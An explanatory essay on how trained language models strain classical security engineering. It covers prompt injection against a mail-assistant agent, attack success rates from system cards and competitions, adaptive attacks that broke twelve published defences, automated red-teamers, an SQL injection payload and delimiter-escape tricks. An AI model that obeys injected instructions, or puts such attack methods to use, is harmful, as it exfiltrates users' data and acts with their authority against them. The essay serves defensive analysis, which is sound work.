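# How machine-learning behaviour changes security engineering

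## What security analysis assumes about a component, and what a trained model is

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep to their rules even when someone attacks them. Security engineers decide which parts of a system to rely on, what each part may do and what happens if a part fails. They developed many of their methods around 1970, when users who did not trust each other began to share one computer, and they designed those methods for components that programmers write. A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from code written line by line. Companies now build such models into software that reads mail, searches files and runs commands, so engineers have to decide how far to rely on them.

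### Policies, boundaries and the parts that have to work

An analysis starts from a security policy, a statement of who may do what with which data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used three categories of violation: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and stopping a legitimate user from using it. They also explained that security is harder to establish than most properties of software because a policy is a negative requirement. An engineer can show that a program prints a report by printing one, but showing that no unauthorised person can ever obtain the report requires thinking of every way someone could try.

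Nobody can defend against every conceivable attacker, so engineers write a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what the defence assumes. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, assumes that the hardware behaves according to its specification. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware on behalf of all other programs. Given that assumption, the document promises, among other things, that users without special privileges can keep their files and memory private from one another. It excludes attackers with physical access to the machine and attacks that need an unrealistic number of attempts, such as billions of trials. It also does not count it as a security bug when a user performs an action they already have the privilege to perform. This last exclusion matters a good deal once a model holds privileges.

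A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and checks belong there. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. "Trusted" here means depended on, not necessarily trustworthy, so any part that can break the policy by misbehaving belongs to the set, even if nobody has good reason to rely on it. Engineers therefore try to keep the set small.

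The reference monitor is the mechanism that does the checking at a boundary. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson's panel worried that an attacker could be a legitimate user who could write and run programs on that machine. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, too many to check realistically. Much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a single flaw could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Anderson proposed that one mechanism make every access decision. It had to be impossible to tamper with, every access had to go through it, and it had to be small enough for people to analyse and test.

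Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the source of the design principles that security engineers still cite. There are eight:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, because ordinary use never exercises the faulty paths and only close inspection will find them.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake then locks out a legitimate user, who complains; the opposite mistake lets an intruder in and may go unnoticed.
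- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery, and be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse an old answer.
- Open design: do not count on attackers being ignorant of how the system works. Keep only the keys secret.
- Separation of privilege: where possible, require two keys and give them to different people or programs.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the permissions that the job needs.
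- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users, since anything shared is a possible path for information.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly without thinking about it.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings. A design that violates one may still be sound, but someone should check it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege were standard practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation had not thrived. The US standards institute NIST lists Anderson's conditions as a control called AC-25, but according to the copy of that entry in CSF Tools' *Reference Monitor*, the control is in none of the standard baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

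Least privilege and complete mediation serve different purposes, and a system needs both. Suppose a payroll program needs to read the salary file. Under least privilege, it may read that file but may not change it or open the medical records. Under complete mediation, the system checks these limits on every route to the data, including the backup copy, the search index and the debugging console. If one of those routes skips the check, the program can use it to bypass even tight limits.

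### How an operating system contains a hostile program

Operating systems combine these ideas. According to MIT's *OS design* lecture notes (2025), designers assume that user code is actively malicious and will try to break out of its isolation, interfere with other programs and trick the kernel into doing something it shouldn't. They assume this of every program, so the kernel never has to work out which ones are actually malicious.

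Two features of the processor make this possible. The processor runs in either user mode or supervisor mode, and in user mode it does not execute instructions that access devices or change the memory layout. It also translates every memory address a program uses through a page table, which the kernel sets up so that the program can reach only its own memory. Only the kernel, which runs in supervisor mode, can alter the page table.

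A program confined like this can compute but cannot affect anything outside itself, so it requests outside actions through a system call. To open a file, it supplies the number that stands for "open" and the file's name, then executes a special instruction. This instruction simultaneously switches the processor to supervisor mode and jumps to a fixed place in the kernel, which the program cannot choose. The kernel's code, which is outside the program, checks that the request is safe (the "file name" could be an address inside the kernel's own memory) and that this user may open this file, then either opens it or refuses.

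The resulting guarantee is that no program can read memory outside its page table, whatever instructions it executes. This does not depend on how programs usually behave, so an attacker cannot get around it by writing a program that behaves unusually.

The guarantee depends on the trusted computing base. *Security Model*, a section of the textbook for MIT's teaching system xv6, acknowledges that designers expect the worst of user code but assume that kernel code has no bugs, even though bug-free kernels are usually impossible to write and people keep finding holes even in mature ones such as Linux. A second limit follows from the Linux exclusion for privileges that a user already holds. The kernel stops a mail program from reading another user's files, but not from sending its own user's files to the wrong person, because the program is allowed to send files.

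### What a model computes

A large language model is a neural network with billions of internal numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Software feeds the model a stretch of existing text, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software adjusts every weight slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model produces fluent text. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, until it mostly follows requests. No one writes the rules that the finished model follows. Developers can describe the behaviour they want and test for it, but a reviewer cannot read the weights the way they would read a program.

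The model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The context window is all the text the model receives at one time, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, documents, and the results of earlier steps. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, whoever wrote it. It keeps nothing from one call to the next. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, ordinary software has stored some text and put it back into the context window.

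For each possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software around it usually turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that three tokens are in the running, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T=0.5$ they are about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the answer is complete. This step is sampling, and because of it, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the same prompt can yield different outputs. An operator can have the software always take the highest-scoring token. That removes the dice,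 but a small change in the wording of the input may still change which token scores highest.

A language model outputs only text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model by itself has no access to files or to the operating system. Developers who want it to act therefore have to supply tools, which they describe in the context window. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a request written in an agreed format, such as one to search the inbox for messages from a particular address. Ordinary software recognises the format, carries out the request, appends the result to the context window and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request, and a model that runs in such a loop is called an agent.

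This is structured much like a system call, in that the model outputs a request and software outside the model acts on it. But a kernel checks the request against a policy first, while a basic agent loop carries it out without that check.

### A mail assistant and its boundaries

Imagine an assistant that a company gives to its employees. One of them, Dana, types requests in plain language. The agent software, which is ordinary code on a company server, holds permissions for three tools: it can read Dana's inbox, search the company's documents and send email in Dana's name. A model chooses which tool to use and with what arguments. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a close relative as an example, an assistant with access to an inbox and a calendar that has to send the day's schedule to the user's boss.)

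Dana asks it to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. The model receives the standing instructions and Dana's request, and outputs a call to read recent mail from the supplier. The software fetches three messages and adds their full text to the context window. The model then outputs a call to search the company's documents for the delivery schedule, and the software adds the results. The third output is a call to send an email, with a recipient and a body. The software sends the email, and the model outputs a message telling Dana that the job is done.

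That path crosses four trust boundaries. The first, between the internet and the inbox, is open by design because an email address is meant to let strangers write to it. The second is where the software copies messages and documents into the context window, putting a stranger's sentences beside Dana's. The third is between the model's output and the agent software, which turns text into actions taken with Dana's authority. The fourth is between the company and the outside world, and the outgoing email crosses it with whatever the model put in the body.

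A reasonable policy for this system would be that the assistant sends mail only to carry out Dana's requests, and that company documents go only to people Dana means to have them. Under a reasonable threat model, the attacker can send Dana any number of emails with any content, but cannot log in as Dana, alter the agent software or change the model's weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assumes much the same attacker, one who controls some of the content an agent comes across and needs no access to the model's internals.

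Suppose one of the supplier's messages contains a prompt injection, a sentence asking the assistant to find the company's price list and mail it to an outside address. If the model outputs the matching tool calls, the software carries them out. This breaks the policy but passes every conventional check. The kernel allows it because the agent software may use the network, and the mail server accepts the request because it carries Dana's valid credentials.

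In this design the only thing that stands between a stranger's message and the send tool is the model's own behaviour. That puts the model inside the trusted computing base, whatever the designer's diagram shows. Christodorescu and colleagues find the same arrangement in many systems with AI components: the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base although its behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would move it out and treat it as a kernel treats a user program. Either way, the engineer has to know which of the usual assumptions about a component still hold, and a trained model breaks four of them:

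1. Engineers can check an ordinary component against an exact specification, but nobody has a precise statement of what a model should output for every possible input.
2. Conventional systems can keep instructions separate from data, while a model receives both as a single sequence of tokens with no reliable mark of who wrote what.
3. A component that passed a test should pass it again under the same conditions, yet with sampling the same input can lead a model to a different action on the next run.
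4. Engineers expect behaviour to change only when somebody changes the code, but retraining can change a model's behaviour and so can stored text, as in an attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts, where an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS and the app went on to send the user's later conversations to the attacker.

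## Failure rates when an attacker chooses the input

An engineer who relies on a model needs to know how often it fails, and the answer depends on who picks the inputs. Reliability is about typical inputs: the failure rate is the share of ordinary requests that go wrong. Security is about the input that an attacker selects after searching for one that works. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs in ordinary use and $A$ is the set of inputs the attacker can send, the two rates are

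$$r_{\text{typical}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure on } x] \qquad r_{\text{attacked}} = \max_{x \in A}\, \Pr[\text{failure on } x]$$

The first is an average and the second is a worst case. The second still contains a probability because of sampling.

Suppose Dana's mail assistant handles 99% of her requests correctly. If she makes 200 requests a month, about two go wrong, and she corrects a misdated meeting or rewrites a clumsy reply. That is good enough for a lot of office work. But an attacker tries different messages until they find a kind that makes the assistant fail, then sends only that kind. The assistant may fail on nearly all of the attacker's messages, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how hard such a message is to find.

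In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a competition that the security company Gray Swan organised and the UK AI Security Institute hosted. According to The Decoder, more than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%. Yet every system broke its own security rules at least once. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share of successful attacks that also work on other models at 15% to 50%.

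### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of success after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. The chance reaches 50% after about 69 attempts, or about 346 if $p$ is 0.2%. Someone attacking by email can easily make that many attempts. The Linux kernel's threat model excludes attacks that need billions of trials, far more than an attacker needs at a 1% success rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, even though the test behind it used an adaptive attacker.

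Published figures, mostly from system cards, allow a test of the independence assumption. System cards are the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Opus 4.5 model describes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests. Gray Swan collected attacks by expert red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission), kept those that worked on several models, and measured the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% against Opus 4.5.

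By 2026 Claude models were close to perfect on that benchmark, so Anthropic switched to a harder one made only of indirect prompt injections. It builds on a competition described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). In the competition, 464 red-teamers made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models and compromised all of them. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they transfer well between models. The last three rows below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

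| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula gives | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula gives too high a number in every row. The gap is very large for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, but for Opus 5 it is small enough that rounding in the published 0.2% could account for most of it.

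The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attempt on scenario $s$ has success rate $p_s$, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_s)^k$ over all scenarios. That expression rises steeply and then flattens as $p_s$ grows, so its average is lower than its value at the average success rate (an instance of Jensen's inequality).

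To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 37% of scenarios never break, and in the other 63% each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate over all scenarios would be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at 10 and 63% at 100, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The figures at one and 100 attempts are enough to determine the split, so only the figure at 10 tests it, and other splits would fit too. The 37% may include scenarios that would break on the thousandth attempt.

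The clustering is directly visible in a test where the agent operates a computer through its screen. Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking (the model writes out its reasoning before it answers) and no added safeguards. That is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked. If every attempt had independently had the same 0.54% chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. An engineer whose product resembles the vulnerable scenario would badly underestimate the risk by relying on the average.

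Attempts are also correlated because attackers repeat themselves. If a trick fails, ten rewordings of it will probably fail too, so they add much less than ten new ideas would. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can raise $p$ from one attempt to the next. The formula holds $p$ fixed, so its result can then be too low.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

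*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker's learning matters. Nasr and colleagues objected that researchers tested defences with a static set of known attacks, or with a generic attack program on a small computing budget. Cryptographers instead assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied that standard to 12 published defences.

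Some of the 12 target prompt injection. Others target jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get a model to do what its developer forbids. The team had four kinds of attack and for each defence picked the ones that seemed most likely to work:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would bring the attack closer to success. Nasr and colleagues still consider these unreliable against language models.
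- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes attacks, receives a score for each, and has its own weights adjusted to score higher.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, discards the weak ones and has a language model write variations on the rest.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants.

Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. The table gives the results of the automated adaptive attacks.

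| Defence | How it works | Result against an adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
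| StruQ | trains the model against injections | success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate classifier flags suspicious text | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | a separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether a model that reads the input can still repeat a secret | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
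| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The same defence can have a very low or very high failure rate depending on the test. On the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The search attack raised all three rates above 95% on the same benchmark. MELON's two figures show how much knowing the design helps an attacker. The search found working attacks partly by luck without that knowledge, but with it soon produced text that behaved differently in the second run.

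On a subset of scenarios where both were tried, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%. The participants also found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

These results have limits. The attackers had large computing budgets, and Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day still protects far less than a cipher that no existing machine could break. Against the detectors, the search attack could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the 71% for PIGuard does not show that it is better than the defences near it in the table. The team also acknowledges that detectors are cheap to install and stop unsophisticated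 attacks.

An evaluation in which testers choose the inputs can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it works. A low attack success rate shows only that the testers' attacks mostly failed, so its value as evidence depends on how hard they tried and whether they knew what they were attacking.

### Better models in 2026

Nasr and colleagues drew a hopeful lesson from older work on image classifiers. Training against a fixed collection of attacks did not make the classifiers robust, but generating new attacks during training did, at least for the kinds of attack covered. OpenAI has since done something similar with language models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed, for instance by following an injected instruction. The defenders earned a reward for resisting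 the attack and still finishing the original task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

In OpenAI's copy of the arena from Dziemian's competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite ranking a year earlier, though with a different attacker and different targets. Training against GPT-Red seems to have helped a great deal. One family of attacks it discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which an attacker sends directly to the model. OpenAI also reports no loss of ordinary capability.

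The 0.05% failure rate was measured against the attacker that helped train the model. On Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 3.1% of single attempts, about 60 times as often, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. The Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, and the two tests differ in more than the attacker. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a developer's rate holds for attacks the developer did not train on.

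Anthropic's own models also improved quickly. In the coding test, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 0.56% against Opus 5, released in July. Both models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards. Anthropic argues that such tests overstate the danger in one respect, because the attacker can practise on the exact test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt.

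Some attackers don't have to experiment on the live system. OpenAI set GPT-Red against a vending machine in its office that an AI agent from Andon Labs was running. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation of it, and it refined its attacks in the simulation before using them on the real machine. There it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. All the failed attempts took place in the simulation, where the machine's operator could not notice them.

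On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, an independent public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks, one of them for indirect prompt injection. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Anthropic's models, which by then included Opus 5.5, were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, and UA.News reports that open models were generally more vulnerable.

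Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, so its independence deserves some scrutiny. It funds the public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Nvidia was its partner in building 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet an Nvidia model ranks last, which is mildly reassuring.

The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% matters a great deal when choosing a model. But even at 2.3%, an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks in about one case in 43, which is important when deciding whether the model can be the only safeguard against a stranger's email causing a message to be sent.

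Training a model on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was broken on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

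The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it on task after task. The tools check for variety by comparing wording, but RL-Hammer's developers found that it could pass this check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had described the same repetition in earlier automated red-teamers. A model trained on thousands of these rewordings therefore learns to resist only a handful of tricks.

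With only 40 tasks, a difference of eight is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The tasks were known weak spots, and the two tools differ in more ways than the size of their output. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the copy that trained on fewer attacks, not easier than a model with no such training. Even so, a vendor's count of attacks is of little use without a count of distinct techniques.

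Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average after training that rewarded the attack tool for new techniques and taught the agent to check each action against the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

### The same model on different surfaces

A model's attack success rate depends on the surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent encounters untrusted text. VentureBeat reports from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company therefore could not use the coding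 result to estimate its risk from deploying the model to click through web forms.

Later Claude models show the same unevenness. The figures below, from the Opus 5 card, are for models using extended thinking without added safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | Graphical computer use (200 attempts) | Web browser (10 attempts) |
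| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |

Mythos 5 looks about as safe as Opus 5 in coding but eight times worse in the browser. Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 on two surfaces and worse on the third. Extended thinking has no consistent effect. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but the rate in the browser was higher with it (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

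The columns differ in how the attacks were produced as well as in the surface attacked. Anthropic trained the coding attacker on earlier models and then used it against the new ones, tuned the computer-use attacker directly on the test cases, and took the browser attacks from professional red-teamers. Comparing developers is even harder because, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only one surface, connections to outside services, and uses known attacks.

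Anyone reporting an attack success rate needs to state the surface attacked, the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge, the safeguards in place, and whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. In one browser test of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts but 63% of scenarios.

### What zero successes can establish

The best-looking result in the Opus 5 card is that, with a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder titled its article on the result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

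Auto mode, which flags suspicious content as it enters the model and blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, accounts for much of the low failure rate. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the number dropped from 81 to 1. For developers who use Opus 5 in their own agent without those safeguards, 11 of 129 is the more appropriate starting estimate.

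There is also a limit to what any zero can show. Suppose the true share of scenarios that would fall is $q$. A test of $n$ independent scenarios then comes out clean with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is the repeated-attempts formula seen from the defender's side. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

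Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For $n = 129$ it gives about 2.3%. A product with no failures in the test could therefore still fall to an attacker within ten attempts in one out of every 43 scenarios.

Counting the 1,290 individual attempts instead would give a valid bound of 0.23% per attempt only if the ten attempts on each scenario were independent. The clustering in Shade's results suggests that they are not.

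The bound also holds only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks in Anthropic's 129 environments. The 2.3% bound does not apply to attacks that someone designs after studying auto mode, because those come from a different distribution. MetaSecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks changed and the defence stayed the same.

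A measured failure rate of zero is weak evidence when the test is small. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.0% for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in graphical computer use, even after 200 attempts. The other 200-attempt percentages in that table are all multiples of 1/14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, and zero failures in 14 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%. The next Opus model, 4.6, had a rate of 78.6% in graphical computer use. Anthropic had said when it reported the Opus 4.5 results that it would develop stronger attacks, and the figures alone don't show whether the model had become weaker or the attacker stronger.

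By the same arithmetic, supporting a claim that attacks would succeed in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 takes about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attack, and a claim of fewer than one in a million takes three million. An alternative is to measure how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. The leaderboard covers jailbreaks and not injections, but a price has an advantage for threat modelling because an engineer can compare it with what an attacker would gain from the price list in Dana's files.

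## Instructions and data in a single stream of text

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, perhaps because of how they take in text. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model acts on it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else, like the supplier's message in Dana's inbox. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the setup as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the data, and the bars join the prompt and data into one string. The attacker controls some of $d$ and uses it to write what looks like more of $p$.

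The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction runs with the victim's credentials. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. The request is harmless when the account holder types it but an attack when it appears in a document that the model is summarising. Because the words are identical, training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this kind of attack. The distinction is less clear when someone types an injection directly into a shop's public chatbot, because that attacker is also a user.

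*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction in it. Dana may rely on the figures in a colleague's report without wanting the colleague to send mail in her name.

### How databases and processors keep the two apart

Software had this problem long before language models, in the form of SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input straight into it, as in `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '<input>'`. If the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name and the rest becomes part of the query. The condition is now true of every row, so the database returns everyone's orders.

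A parameterised query prevents this attack without anyone having to recognise it. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`, and the database determines from this what operations to perform. The visitor's input arrives separately and fills the slot as a value to compare. Since the database never parses the input as SQL, the strange name matches no customer.

Processors have a similar protection. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more input than it has room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the attacker gets the processor to run it as code. Operating systems now mark each region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and the processor will not run anything from a writable region. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in executable memory. The protection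 is therefore incomplete, but it still stops injected bytes from running, whatever they contain.

Both cures give data a place of its own and have a mechanism that treats that place differently whatever is in it. A language model has neither. Its first step is to look up each token in a table and replace it with a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in Dana's request as in a stranger's email. The model then repeatedly updates each position in the text with a weighted mixture of information from other positions, a step called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that mixture by source. In simplified form, position $c$ takes in

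$$h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} v_j$$

where $T$ is the set of trusted positions, $U$ the untrusted ones, $v_j$ the information from position $j$ and $\alpha_{cj}$ its weight. Both sums end up in the same list of numbers, from which the model goes on to compute its next token. The untrusted part can't simply be zero, because a model that took in nothing from an email could not summarise it.

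Hines and colleagues compare the single stream of instructions and data to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same wire as voices. Hobbyists known as phreakers imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do that with current language models.

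### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. Its author was David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the centre's technical director for platforms research. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

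1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and all it does is predict the next token.
2. No mechanism in the model guarantees that it will never act on certain tokens.
3. Developers can teach a model to prefer some instructions to others, but a learned preference holds most of the time, not always.
4. Attackers can reword an attack in endless ways until they find a wording for which the preference fails.
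5. Prompt injection is therefore a risk to reduce, and engineers should not expect a fix that removes it.

David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there is a "good chance" it never will be in the way SQL injection was. He presents this as likely, not proven, though in one place he says flatly, as his own view, that the risk can't be mitigated. His advice holds even if this is only likely. He recommends limiting the damage an attack can do and, where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, considering not using a language model at all. He also worries about timing, because SQL injection was known in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protection.

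### Marking the data

The software has a record of where each piece of text came from, even if the model doesn't, so it can mark the untrusted parts. The simplest marks are delimiters, symbols placed before and after a document, with an instruction to obey nothing between them. But an attacker who learns the symbols can write the closing one in the middle of an email, so that the rest of the email appears to be outside the document.

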